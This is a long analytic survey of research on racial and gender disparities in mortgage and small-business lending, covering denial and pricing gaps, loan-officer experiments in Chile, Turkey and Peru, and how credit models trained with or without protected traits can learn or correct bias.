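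Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used the same two years of confidential data and found a larger unexplained gap. They studied 4.1 million applications for ordinary 30-year purchase loans. The black-white gap in denial rates fell from 8.4 percentage points to 3.2 when they controlled for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, and to 2.7 when they also compared applicants at the same lender. Lenders denied 5.3% of white applicants for these loans, so the remaining gap means a black applicant was still about 50% more likely to be denied. The Boston study found a similar relative difference, although it had many more controls.

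Lewis-Faupel and Tenev did not set out to test for discrimination, but they say their estimates suggest an upper limit on its effect across the whole market. That limit applies only to discrimination in the final decision, not to earlier treatment that went unrecorded.

### What else could explain the remainder

Some of the remaining gap comes from risk that HMDA does not record. Among applicants with the same recorded risk factors, the automated systems recommended denial 1.5 percentage points more often for black applicants than for white ones. Since the systems cannot use race, black applicants must have been weaker on average in some factor that the systems use but the researchers cannot observe, such as cash reserves. This seems to explain only a little of lenders' behavior directly, since adding the system's recommendation to the other controls lowers black excess denials only from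 2.4 points to 2.0. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the unexplained gap in the systems' recommendations is close to zero, so these factors do little to explain why lenders denied them more often.

Lenders may still hold everyone to tougher standards than the systems do on these unrecorded factors, and minority applicants may fail to meet those standards more often. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, using only its decisions on white applicants. They then compared each lender's strictness with its excess denials of minority applicants, and for black applicants the correlation was 0.63. Excess denials of black applicants averaged 0.7 points at the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. The recorded data and the systems' recommendations show no sign that the strict lenders attracted riskier applicants.

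Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unrecorded risk explains at least part of the remainder, and that 1 to 2 points therefore overstates disparate treatment. But biased lenders could produce the same correlation. If bias multiplied a black applicant's odds of denial by 1.25 at every lender, it would add 1.1 points to the black denial rate at a lender that denies 4.5% of white applicants, and 3.5 points at one that denies 17.6%. These two white denial rates differ by about as much as those of the lenient and strict thirds, and the resulting gaps are not far from the actual ones.

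Loan performance gives the researchers' explanation some support. Among 48 lenders whose FHA and veterans' loans the researchers could follow, borrowers at the stricter ones were less likely to fall 60 days behind within a year, even after controlling for recorded risk. Strict lenders therefore seem to screen out risk that HMDA data don't capture. The researchers could not compare races at each lender with these data, so the results don't show whether lenders applied their standards equally.

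Three other tests examined excess denials where one might expect more bias. Excess denials were not higher in counties where a few lenders dominate and could discriminate with less risk of losing business to competitors. They were somewhat higher in areas where people made more racist Google searches, but so was the unexplained gap in the automated systems' recommendations, which suggests that unrecorded risk differs more between groups in those areas. Fintech lenders, which process applications mostly online, had excess denials of black applicants of about 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for other lenders. If prejudice in face-to-face meetings were the main cause, fintech lenders should have had the smaller figure.

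The reasons lenders gave for denials leave more room for unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed excess denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. This can happen because an applicant fails to send a document or because the lender gives her less help with the paperwork. In a federal survey of people who had obtained mortgages, black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays, which 21% of all borrowers reported. Lenders also cited credit history or debt-to-income ratio for some excess denials, especially of black applicants, even though the comparison already held credit scores and debt ratios fixed. This may be innocent, since a credit score leaves out some of a credit history, but Bhutta and colleagues suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that do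 it often.

They also checked for two kinds of discrimination that happen before the decision. In the same survey, borrowers' own reports of their income gave no sign that lenders understated minority incomes more often, though the survey did not include anyone whose application failed. Among existing homeowners who contacted a lender in mid-2020, black homeowners were at least as likely as white ones to apply, and Hispanic homeowners were somewhat less likely. That data did not include first-time buyers, who may be easier to discourage.

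### What the authors do not claim

Bhutta and colleagues test for disparate treatment, not disparate impact. They note that strict overlays may harm minority applicants without being fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. They also write that past or present discrimination elsewhere, for example by employers, may explain some of the difference in credit scores, as may errors and gaps in credit data. Controlling for credit score tests whether a lender treated two people with the same score alike, but not whether the score measures both of them equally well.

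Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) do not say that prejudice has disappeared, and their wording became more cautious over time. In the 2022 version, they found that differential treatment had played "a limited role" in denial gaps. The American Bankers Association's magazine, ABA Banking Journal, repeated the phrase in its headline, *Fed study finds ‘limited role’ for racial bias in mortgage lending* (2022), and quoted the researchers as calling efforts against mortgage discrimination "largely successful." By 2024 they had changed this to "some success," and said only that the role was more limited than previous research suggested. In both versions they warned that open discrimination could return if enforcement weakened.

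They also argue that stronger enforcement could do little to shrink the remaining gap. That follows if enforcement means checking final decisions for disparate treatment. It is less clear if enforcement also covers poor service, which their survey evidence suggests is a problem, or overlays that exclude people without reducing losses.

### The Markup's analysis and the missing credit score

Journalists at The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, had reached a much more alarming conclusion from the public version of the same data. Their analysis, described in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), covered 2.4 million applications for conventional purchase loans in 2019. Their model had 17 variables, including income, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, but not credit scores, which the government withholds from the public file.

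Compared with similar white applicants, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for black applicants, 1.7 times for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 times for Latino applicants. The gaps varied by place, and in Chicago the odds for black applicants were 2.5 times as high. Except among applicants with the heaviest debts, lenders approved black applicants who earned over $100,000 less often than white applicants who earned under $100,000 and had similar debt ratios. Seven large lenders were at least twice as likely to deny black or Latino applicants as similar white ones.

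The Mortgage Bankers Association objected in *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that the analysis ignored credit scores and credit histories and excluded FHA loans, which serve borrowers with low scores and small down payments. Fairway Independent Mortgage, one of the seven lenders, told The Markup that its own analysis, which controlled for credit, found no significant racial differences. The reporter replied in Marketplace's *How mortgage algorithms perpetuate racial disparity in home lending* that government researchers had found higher denial rates for people of color even with credit scores held constant.

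In the confidential data, credit scores explain a large part of the gap, so The Markup's ratios overstate unequal treatment. But a gap remains after researchers account for the scores, and leaving out FHA loans did not create it. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, the excess denial rate for Black applicants is 2.3 percentage points for FHA purchase loans and 1.5 for conventional ones.

The two results also look further apart than they are because they use different units. The Markup reported "80% more likely", which multiplies the odds of denial by 1.8, while the Federal Reserve economists reported a gap of 2 percentage points. If an applicant has a 5% chance of denial, multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises it to 8.7%, an increase of 3.7 points, so the comparison is closer to 3.7 points against 2.

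The Markup also blamed the automated underwriting systems, whose recommendations are not in the public file. The confidential file shows that the systems recommend denying black applicants nearly three times as often as white applicants. Most of that difference disappears when researchers compare applicants with the same recorded finances. The remaining complaint is that the systems rely on savings and credit history, and past discrimination may have left black families worse off in both. Bhutta and colleagues' test does not address this.

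### Prices, quotas and automation

A lender can approve applicants fairly and still charge some borrowers more. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied interest rates on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee or the FHA insures. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cover the losses if a borrower defaults, in return for a fee based on the borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio. A difference in rates between two borrowers with the same score and ratio therefore reflects the lender's pricing, not the risk of default.

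Black and Latino borrowers paid more than white borrowers of equal risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. An earlier working-paper version put the total at $765 million. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), that version found a difference of 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on purchase loans. That is about $200 a year on a $250,000 loan.

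The findings on automation changed too. In the working paper, the rate difference on purchase loans was 5.3 basis points at fintech lenders, and algorithmic lenders did not reject minority applicants more often, while face-to-face lenders rejected them about 6% more often. In the published version, fintech lenders had about the same rate differences as other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller ones only on some FHA loans. The published version's rejection estimates are weak evidence on bias because they do not control for credit scores, as Bhutta and colleagues note.

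Bartlett and colleagues define discrimination more broadly than the denial studies do. They include any pricing practice that costs minority borrowers more and does not reflect credit risk. Charging more to people who are unlikely to compare lenders would count, and an algorithm can do this without knowing anyone's race.

Other researchers find much smaller price differences. After controlling for risk and lender, Bhutta and colleagues estimate that black borrowers paid 1 basis point more than white borrowers in 2018 and 2019, and Hispanic borrowers 2, plus slightly higher fees. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing borrowers at the same lender. In Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's data, Hispanic borrowers paid 9.6 basis points more than white borrowers with similar scores and ratios, but only 2.0 more than those at the same lender. Most of the Hispanic gap therefore arises because Hispanic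 borrowers use more expensive lenders, a difference that market-wide comparisons include but same-lender comparisons leave out. Borrowers can also pay up front for a lower rate, and economists disagree about how much of the gap comes from borrowers' choices rather than the options lenders offer them.

Loan officers' incentives offer a way to look for bias without credit scores. Officers often have monthly quotas, which give them more reason to push borderline applications through near the end of the month. There is no obvious reason for applicants' finances to change on the same schedule. If the black-white gap shrinks as the deadline approaches, officers were probably using their discretion against black applicants earlier in the month. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu tested this in *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* (2023). According to Bhutta and colleagues, Giacoletti's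 team started from a gap of 7 points, without controls for credit score or debt, and attributed at least half of it to disparate treatment.

That would be at least 3.5 points, more than the whole remainder in Bhutta and colleagues' own study. The test doesn't require a complete list of risk factors, but it does require the mix of applicants to stay the same through the month, or at least to change in the same way for both groups. That may not be true if paperwork delays, which black borrowers report more often, push more of their loans toward the end of the month.

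Automation made a clearer difference in the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave federally guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), in *Automation and Racial Disparities in Small Business Lending*, found that black-owned businesses were more likely than similar businesses to get these loans from fintech lenders. Small banks lent more to black-owned businesses after automating their processing, which mostly meant that staff no longer chose whose paperwork to handle. Lenders had little reason to worry about default, so unrecorded credit risk is an unlikely explanation. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about mortgage algorithms, which have to predict repayment.

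### After 2019

More recent mortgage data still contain an unexplained denial gap. In *The Case of Missing Mortgages*, a draft from HUD, Dimova examines applications from 2018 to 2023, controlling for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio. Black and Native American applicants were the most likely to be denied, followed by Hispanic applicants. Dimova estimates that lenders would have made about 290,000 more mortgages over the six years if they had denied minority applicants at the same rate as white applicants with similar recorded risk.

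Dimova's 290,000 denials come to about 48,000 a year. Dimova does not treat this figure as a count of discriminatory denials, since missing information such as employment history may explain some of them. Applying the gaps that remain after Bhutta and colleagues' controls to the black, Hispanic and Asian applicants in their sample gives about 27,000 denials for 2018 and 2019 together. Their sample leaves out many types of loan, and they control for more factors than Dimova does.

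The gap in interest rates may have closed recently. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Racial and Ethnic Mortgage Rate Disparities, 2000-2023* reports that borrowers in mostly black and Hispanic neighborhoods paid higher rates than similar borrowers in mostly white ones every year from 2000 to 2022, but not in 2023. One year of somewhat uncertain data is not enough to show that the gap is gone for good.

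### What a model would learn from these records

A group-blind model trained on the confidential 2018 and 2019 decisions, with credit scores included, would spread any extra denials of black applicants across everyone with the same inputs. If black applicants were 10% of those with a given set of inputs, and lenders denied them 2 percentage points more often than the rest, the model's predicted denial rate for everyone with those inputs would rise by 0.2 points. If black applicants were half of those with the same inputs, it would rise by 1 point. At the average lender, this would seldom change a decision except for applicants near the cutoff.

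Excess denials vary widely between lenders, however. At least ten of the 100 largest had excess denials of 4 points or more for each of the three minority groups. Excess denials of black applicants were also higher at low credit scores, where more applicants are close to the cutoff. A model that a lender trains on its own decisions could therefore learn a much larger bias than the national average.

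Leaving out credit scores could do more harm than the bias in the lending decisions. The public file omits them, so a model trained on it would estimate creditworthiness from the remaining inputs, including location, because average scores differ between neighborhoods. The model would then underrate applicants with good credit who live where scores are low, and in many cities a disproportionate number of these applicants would be black. Underwriters who had seen their scores might well have approved them.

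## Women applicants: loan-officer experiments and credit models trained without gender

Most evidence on race in mortgage lending comes from lenders' files, and much of the dispute is over what those files leave out. Researchers have also studied gender through experiments in which loan officers judged requests that differed only in the applicant's gender. Some officers treated women worse, though not always in ways that approval records would show. Models trained on repayment raise a separate problem because in some lenders' data, women repay better than men with similar records, and a model without gender as an input may miss the difference.

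### Chile: matched borrowers, identical requests

Researchers often test employers for bias by sending them invented résumés, but banks check an applicant's identity first. For *Bad Taste* (2020), Montoya, Parrado and colleagues therefore recruited 404 real people in Chile and told them which loans to request. The women, 58% of the group, closely matched the men in income, education, employment and credit history. Participants were between 25 and 35, and none had a loan in default.

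The researchers gave each participant four loan requests to email, for amounts between $1,500 and $13,500. The emails used standard wording and went to 629 loan officers at nine banks, chosen at random within each participant's region. Participants could answer an officer's questions but could not negotiate. They sent about 1,300 of the 1,616 requests.

Officers approved 31% of the requests they received. They approved about 29% of requests from women and about 35% from men, so the rate for women was 6.4 percentage points, or 18.3%, lower. Approval rates differ by about as much between applicants in the fourth and seventh tenths of the income distribution. With the unsent requests taken into account, the gender gap is 5.7 to 7.9 points.

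Before the experiment, the officers reported in a survey what mix of male and female clients they would ideally have. The 28% who wanted more men than women approved women 17 percentage points less often than men. Among the other officers, the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. Most of the effect came from male officers who preferred male clients. The survey answers seem to reflect real preferences, because these men were also much less likely than other male officers to give a spare lottery ticket to a colleague with a woman's name.

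An officer might prefer male clients because he thinks women are more likely to default, which economists call statistical discrimination, or because he likes dealing with men more, which they call taste-based discrimination. Chilean women default less often than men (2.8% compared with 4.0% in 2017). The researchers told half of the officers that women repay better. In the published version, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) report that biased officers changed their beliefs but went on discriminating. Mistaken beliefs about repayment are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

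The banking regulator's records cover all requests for installment loans from 2013 to 2016, with applicants' incomes, debts and credit scores. When Montoya and colleagues controlled for these, women and men had practically the same approval rate, even among people of the same age who asked for similar amounts.

The experiment is the better test of how officers treat women, because the researchers chose who applied and which officer received the request. Real applicants make those choices themselves, and women may avoid officers who treat them badly. The women who apply may also be safer borrowers than their files suggest, in which case equal approval rates would mean that officers held women to a stricter standard. But the experiment covered only young people, mostly new to the bank, who applied by email and could not bargain, so the gap may be smaller for other customers. A lender that checked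 the regulator's records for a gender gap before training a model on them would have found none to correct.

### Turkey: the same file under another name

In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2021) asked bankers to judge old loan applications, which let them vary the applicant's gender while holding everything else fixed. They took 100 real files from small businesses that had applied to a large Turkish bank and replaced each applicant's name with a common male or female one. Half of the applicants had repaid their loans, a quarter had defaulted, and the bank had refused the rest.

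The participants were 334 of the bank's loan officers and supervisors, who believed they were doing a general training exercise. Each judged four files in the first round, and no one saw the same file twice. They earned points toward prizes for approving loans that had been repaid and lost points for approving loans that had defaulted.

The loan officers rejected almost 40% of the files, and a woman's name made no clear difference. The rejection rate was an estimated 0.8 percentage points lower for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 4.0 points higher. The experiment could have missed a small bias against women in approvals, but probably not one as large as the bias in Chile.

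The bias appeared in the conditions attached to approval. Bankers required a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't, for 27% of the applications they approved. They were 6 percentage points more likely to require one when the file had a woman's name. The difference was largest for the best applications. For loans that had been repaid in real life, they asked for a guarantor in 20% of cases under a man's name and 30% under a woman's, which was about the same as the 29% under a man's name for loans that had defaulted.

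Bankers also estimated each applicant's chance of repaying, and their estimates were about the same under male and female names, so they did not think women were riskier. The extra demands came mostly from younger and less experienced staff, and from those who scored high on an implicit association test, which measures how much faster someone sorts words when male words are paired with career words than when female words are. Staff who scored above the median were 11 percentage points more likely to ask for a guarantor if the applicant was a woman. The bias was also stronger, at almost 10 percentage points, in industries where men own most of the businesses.

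Unlike in Chile, the banker's gender made no significant difference, although female staff had stronger stereotypes on average. The two experiments differ in many ways. The one in Chile involved real decisions on consumer loans, while this one involved business loans and a training session. Montoya and colleagues warn that bankers may behave differently in a laboratory, where they never deal with the applicant.

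A model trained on the Turkish decisions would learn little or no bias against women if it predicted approval, but a good deal if it predicted when to require a guarantor. If a woman could not find a guarantor, the effect on a model would depend on whether the bank recorded her application as approved, denied or withdrawn.

### Higher rates in Italy, smaller loans in Peru

Women who get loans may also pay more for them. In *Do Women Pay More for Credit?*, Alesina, Lotti and Mistrulli (2009) studied overdrafts that Italian banks gave to very small firms and self-employed people. Women paid higher interest rates than men, even after the researchers controlled for the type of business, the borrower and the local credit market. They found no evidence that women were riskier, and a lack of credit history did not explain the difference.

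Women paid higher rates than men at the same bank, so the gap did not arise because women used more expensive banks. In the US mortgage data, by contrast, Hispanic borrowers' choice of lender accounted for most of their higher rates. VoxEU's *Do Italian credit markets discriminate against women?* reports that a woman whose guarantor was another woman paid a rate 0.6% higher. Since this was not an experiment, unrecorded differences between borrowers could explain some of the gap, but the higher rates are hard to justify if women are no riskier.

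A bank's pilot program in Peru allowed a direct comparison between loan officers and an automatic rule. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) studied small-business owners who applied in 2012 and 2013. All of them took a test of personality, intelligence and honesty. The bank automatically offered a loan to applicants who scored above a threshold, with the amount based on the score. A loan officer reviewed the applications of those who scored below it.

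Applicants just below and just above the threshold should be similar, so differences in their outcomes can be attributed to the method of approval. Just below it, officers offered loans to about 80% of both men and women. But only about 30% of the women took out a new loan from any lender within six months, compared with 48% of the men, and women's loans were 61% smaller. Above the threshold, men and women did not differ significantly in borrowing or loan size. Automatic approval did not increase defaults, and women defaulted less than men on both sides of the threshold.

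Arraiz and colleagues conclude that officers offered women worse terms and that many women turned them down. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe the terms of the offers women refused. The comparison of who borrowed includes only 279 applicants, and the evidence that automation helped women more than men is significant only at the 10% level. The bank was new to small-business lending, so its officers may have been inexperienced, like the more biased bankers in Turkey.

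The Peruvian score avoided the officers' bias partly because no officer's decision went into it. Its developers compared borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted, and owners of more profitable businesses with owners of less profitable ones. A score trained on the bank's own approvals and loan sizes could have learned to offer women less.

Automated advice differs from automated approval because loan officers can choose when to follow it. In a 2026 conference paper, Jung reports that paying officers for performance made them screen more carefully and eliminated their gender bias. But when officers had help from generative AI, they were more likely to follow its suggestions to approve weak applications if the applications had male names.

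### How leaving out gender can hurt women

A lender might try to avoid discriminating against women by training a model on repayment records without gender data. Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov, David Hardoon and Adrienne Heinrich tested that approach in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022). They trained models on public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, and simulated the company's lending under different laws. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Ovchinnikov explains that Singapore lets lenders collect applicants' gender and use it in models. Canada and the European Union let them collect it but not use it to decide on individual loans, and the US generally bans both collection and use.

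Ovchinnikov illustrates the problem with work experience. Suppose experienced workers repay better than inexperienced ones, women repay better than men with the same experience, and women tend to have less experience. A woman with three years of experience may then be as good a risk as a man with five. The following invented figures for 1,000 past borrowers fit that description:

| Borrowers who repaid | Three years' experience | Five years' experience |
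|---|---|---|
| Men | 258 of 300 (86%) | 470 of 500 (94%) |
| Women | 94 of 100 (94%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Everyone | 352 of 400 (88%) | 568 of 600 (94.7%) |

Suppose the lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $900 on each default. It breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay, so it approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90%. A group-aware model, which uses the first two rows, approves every woman, approves the men with five years of experience, and refuses the men with three.

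A group-blind model can use only the last row. It predicts an 88% chance of repayment for everyone with three years of experience, so the lender refuses the women along with the men. Those women would have repaid 94% of the time, but three-quarters of the past borrowers with the same experience were men, so the prediction mostly reflects how often men repaid.

In general, let $r$ be 1 if a borrower repays, and let $\delta(X)$ be women's advantage in repayment over men with the same inputs $X$. With enough data, the group-blind model learns

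$$E(r \mid X) = E(r \mid X, \text{woman}) - P(\text{man} \mid X)\,\delta(X)$$

For women with three years of experience, the predicted repayment rate is $94\% - 0.75 \times 8\% = 88\%$. The model underestimates women's repayment most when they are a small minority of borrowers and their repayment advantage is large. If women repaid less often than men with the same inputs, $\delta$ would be negative and leaving out gender would help them.

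Where lenders may collect gender but not use it in decisions, they can use it to rebalance the training data. In the example, the lender could count each woman four times, so that the 200 women carry as much weight as the 800 men. The learned repayment rate for people with three years of experience then rises to 90.6%, and the lender approves all of them. This includes the 300 men, on whom it loses money. If the next 1,000 applicants are just like the past borrowers, the three models give these results:

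| Model | Women approved | Men approved | Profit | Share of approved women / men who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 200 of 200 | 500 of 800 | $32,000 | 96% / 94% |
| Leaves out gender | 100 of 200 | 500 of 800 | $28,000 | 98% / 94% |
| Leaves out gender, rebalanced data | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | $20,000 | 96% / 91% |

In the simulations with Home Credit's data, leaving out gender made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Rebalancing the data generally reduced discrimination but cost the lender some profit. Using gender only to choose the model's settings, such as the number of variables, also reduced discrimination but slightly lowered profit.

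For the figure of 2.8, the researchers measured discrimination by positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants in each group who repay. In the example, leaving out gender doubles the difference between women and men on this measure, from 2 points to 4. But the 2-point difference exists even when the lender holds everyone to the same 90% standard, because many approved women are well above the cutoff. The same problem undermined comparisons of default rates in the Boston debate. The rebalanced model has the largest difference, 5 points, although it refuses no women. The measure can therefore be a poor guide to whether women get loans.

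The small effect on profit suggests that few decisions changed, or that the changes involved applicants close to the break-even point. A lender has little financial reason to lobby for the right to use gender if it gains only 0.25%, but for women near the cutoff, the difference can determine whether they get a loan. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that the group-blind model at a US fintech lender also overestimated women's risk.

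### Guessing gender from other inputs

A lender that operates in several countries can also train a second model to predict gender, using data from countries where it is allowed to collect that information, and use the predictions where it isn't. INSEAD Knowledge reports that this model predicted gender correctly up to 91% of the time. Using its predictions in the lending model reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

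The guesses of gender come entirely from other inputs, such as an applicant's job or borrowing history. If the lending model already has those inputs, the guesses add no new information about the applicant. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the model would learn how women with each set of inputs repay without needing the guesses. The improvement must therefore come from practical limits, since a model trained on a finite number of loans may miss a pattern that is easy to find with a column for gender.

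Proxies can therefore help women in a repayment model. The proxy in the two-district town hurt group B because the model was learning from officers' biased decisions. The effect of banning gender itself also depends on what the model learns from. If a lender trained a model on the decisions in the Chilean experiment and included gender, the model would learn to approve women less often than identical men, so a ban would help women. A ban would hurt women in a repayment model if they repay better than comparable men.

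This also makes it hard to interpret *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), which tested twelve versions of a credit model. All passed three standard fairness tests, which compare approvals or errors between groups. SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input, showed that the main default model relied heavily on demographic inputs, sometimes more than on economic ones. After the researchers removed the sensitive inputs, the remaining financial variables still contributed differently to predictions for men and women. The researchers conclude that information about gender leaks into the model and that the fairness tests miss bias.

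Leakage is a reasonable concern, but differences in how features contribute to men's and women's predictions do not establish that the model harms anyone. If men have higher incomes on average, income will contribute differently to their predictions even in a model that treats every dollar alike. Finding out whether the model disadvantages women would require comparing their predicted repayment with their actual repayment.

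### Whether the repayment advantage is real

The case for including gender depends on women being better risks than men with the same records. Repayment data cannot fully settle this, because lenders observe repayment only on the loans they approve (the selective labels problem). If officers used unwritten impressions to approve only unusually safe women, a model that uses gender would underestimate the risk of lending to women in general. If the lender then replaced its officers with the model, it would approve riskier women than it expected.

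Montoya and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap in Chile, where women's advantage remains after controls for the borrower and the loan, but those controls can't capture unwritten impressions. Guarantors could have a similar effect. Turkish loan officers said a guarantor's main purpose is to pressure the borrower to repay. If banks ask women for guarantors more often than they ask men, that pressure may explain some of women's good repayment, and a model that includes gender but not guarantors would attribute that effect to gender.

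Women are not always lower-risk borrowers than men. Alesina and colleagues found only that Italian women were no riskier than men, and among the Turkish applicants, men and women had similar credit scores. A lender would need to check its own data, which it can do only if it knows which borrowers are women.

Even where the advantage is real, a group-aware model treats individual men worse. In the example, a man with three years of experience is refused a loan that a woman with an identical file gets, although he has an 86% chance of repaying. This is plainly disparate treatment. Supporters of group-aware models can answer that the group-blind model also disadvantages some people because of others' behavior, since it refuses women because of how men repay. Both points are true, and more accurate predictions will not settle which matters more.

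Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, said in MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) that allowing the use of gender could let bad actors use race and gender to discriminate in ways that are "very hard to police." He also worried about unintended harm to transgender and nonbinary people, whom a model with two gender categories would fit badly.

Collecting gender only for testing would avoid much of this. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, argues for updating the law so that models can use responsibly collected data about protected traits. In Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour*, he and his co-authors say lenders could at least use the data to measure bias in their models and adjust how they sample and train, provided someone holds them accountable for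 any harm.

### The Apple Card inquiry

The dispute over gender data became public in 2019, when customers said the Apple Card, which Apple offered with the bank Goldman Sachs, discriminated against women. INSEAD Knowledge describes a woman who had a better credit record than her husband, but his credit limit was 20 times hers and the company turned down her request for an increase. Goldman replied that it did not make decisions based on gender and did not know its applicants' gender or marital status.

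The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and in 2021 found no violation of fair lending law. According to INSEAD Knowledge, this was because the company had not used gender data to develop its algorithms. An investigator can check this by examining the model's inputs and training data. The absence of gender data is good evidence against the simplest kind of disparate treatment, in which a model scores women lower because they are women.

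The model could have underrated women even though gender was not among its inputs. To test this, an investigator would have to compare predicted and actual default rates separately for men and women. Since the bank did not ask for gender, the investigator would first have to infer it, for example from first names. Even then, the test would cover only people who received a card.

Ovchinnikov uses the Apple Card to introduce his argument that leaving out gender can hurt women, but the mechanism he describes does not explain this complaint. A group-blind model gives a man and a woman with identical inputs the same credit limit, which harms the woman if she is a better risk. If the wife's limit was one-twentieth of her husband's, the model must have used information that differed between them. Spouses who share their money can still have different incomes and accounts in their own names. Some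 of those differences may result from unequal treatment, for instance if earlier lenders put the family's loans in the husband's name.

One couple's experience cannot show whether the model did this to women in general. One critic of the current rules, quoted in MIT Technology Review, said that without gender data, biases come to light only when customers tweet about them. Under Regulation B's exception for self-tests, a US card issuer could look for a pattern of bias before customers notice one.

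## An experiment with mortgage records: known bias added, then learned

A real lending record does not show which denials were unfair, so nobody can use it to check directly whether a model has copied them or a repair has removed them. Tenev therefore altered real mortgage decisions to add known unfair denials, trained models on the altered record, and compared their predictions with the lenders' original decisions.

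### Making a biased record

Tenev started with 2,067,993 applications from the 2018 HMDA data, all for conventional 30-year loans to buy a home. Lenders denied 6.5% of them. About 149,000 of the applicants were Hispanic or Latino, and lenders denied 9.5% of that group. Tenev picked approved Hispanic applicants at random and changed their decision labels to "denied" until the group's denial rate had doubled to about 19%. He changed a little over 14,000 labels, about 11% of the group's approvals. He did not change the labels of any other applicants.

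Tenev then trained a model with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The inputs were credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, income, state, county and several facts about the property. They did not include ethnicity. He trained the model on 80% of the applications and tested it on the rest. He set the cutoff so the model would deny 7.2% of applicants, the overall denial rate in the altered record.

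The table gives denial rates for this group-blind model and for three attempts at repair. The last column is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random application that was originally denied as riskier than a random one that was originally approved. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Hispanic or Latino denied | Others denied | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |
| Altered record | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
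| Group-blind model | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Fairness penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favorable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |

Leaving ethnicity out of the model did little to close the gap in denial rates. The gap was 3.3 percentage points in the original decisions, 13.1 in the altered record and 10.9 under the model without ethnicity.

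Tenev made his changes at random, so the model could not repeat them one by one, but it could use inputs such as the county as proxies for ethnicity. Suppose that, for some set of inputs, the altered record shows a 95% approval rate for non-Hispanic applicants and 85% for Hispanic ones. A group-blind model predicts an approval rate of 87% in a county where 80% of such applicants are Hispanic, and 94.8% in a county where 2% are.

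Some of the model's gap would probably have appeared without the added bias, because a cutoff can widen a gap even if the record is fair. Suppose a lender doesn't discriminate and, in both groups, approves 70% of applicants with good credit and 30% of those with poor credit, based partly on things the file doesn't record. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have good credit, the lender approves 54% of A and 42% of B. A model that approves applicants whose predicted chance of approval is above 50% approves everyone with good credit and nobody else, so it approves 60% of A and 30% of B. The gap grows from 12 points to 30.

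Tenev also warns that an examiner could easily mistake the group-blind model for an unbiased one. The model's predictions depend entirely on factors other than ethnicity, so an examiner who controlled for all of those factors would find no remaining effect of ethnicity.

### Three repairs

The three repair methods use ethnicity during training, but two applicants with the same credit score, county and other inputs get the same prediction whatever their ethnicity. Tenev takes no position on whether a lender could lawfully use ethnicity in this way.

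The fairness penalty comes from Ravichandran, Khurana and colleagues (2020), in *FairXGBoost*, who worked at American Express. Let $p_i$ be the predicted chance of approval, $y_i$ be 1 if the lender approved the applicant, and $s_i$ be 1 if the applicant belongs to the majority. Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \mu \sum_i \left[s_i \ln p_i + (1-s_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

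The first sum penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes predictions that track group membership, and $\mu$ sets its weight. For a set of applicants who all get the same prediction, the best value is

$$p = \frac{\bar y - \mu \bar s}{1-\mu}$$

where $\bar y$ is the share approved and $\bar s$ the share who belong to the majority. Tenev used $\mu = 0.2$. Take two counties where lenders approved 90% of similar applicants. If the majority makes up 95% of them in one county and 75% in the other, the formula gives predictions of 88.8% and 93.8%. The penalty raises scores where minority applicants are common, whether or not anyone discriminated there.

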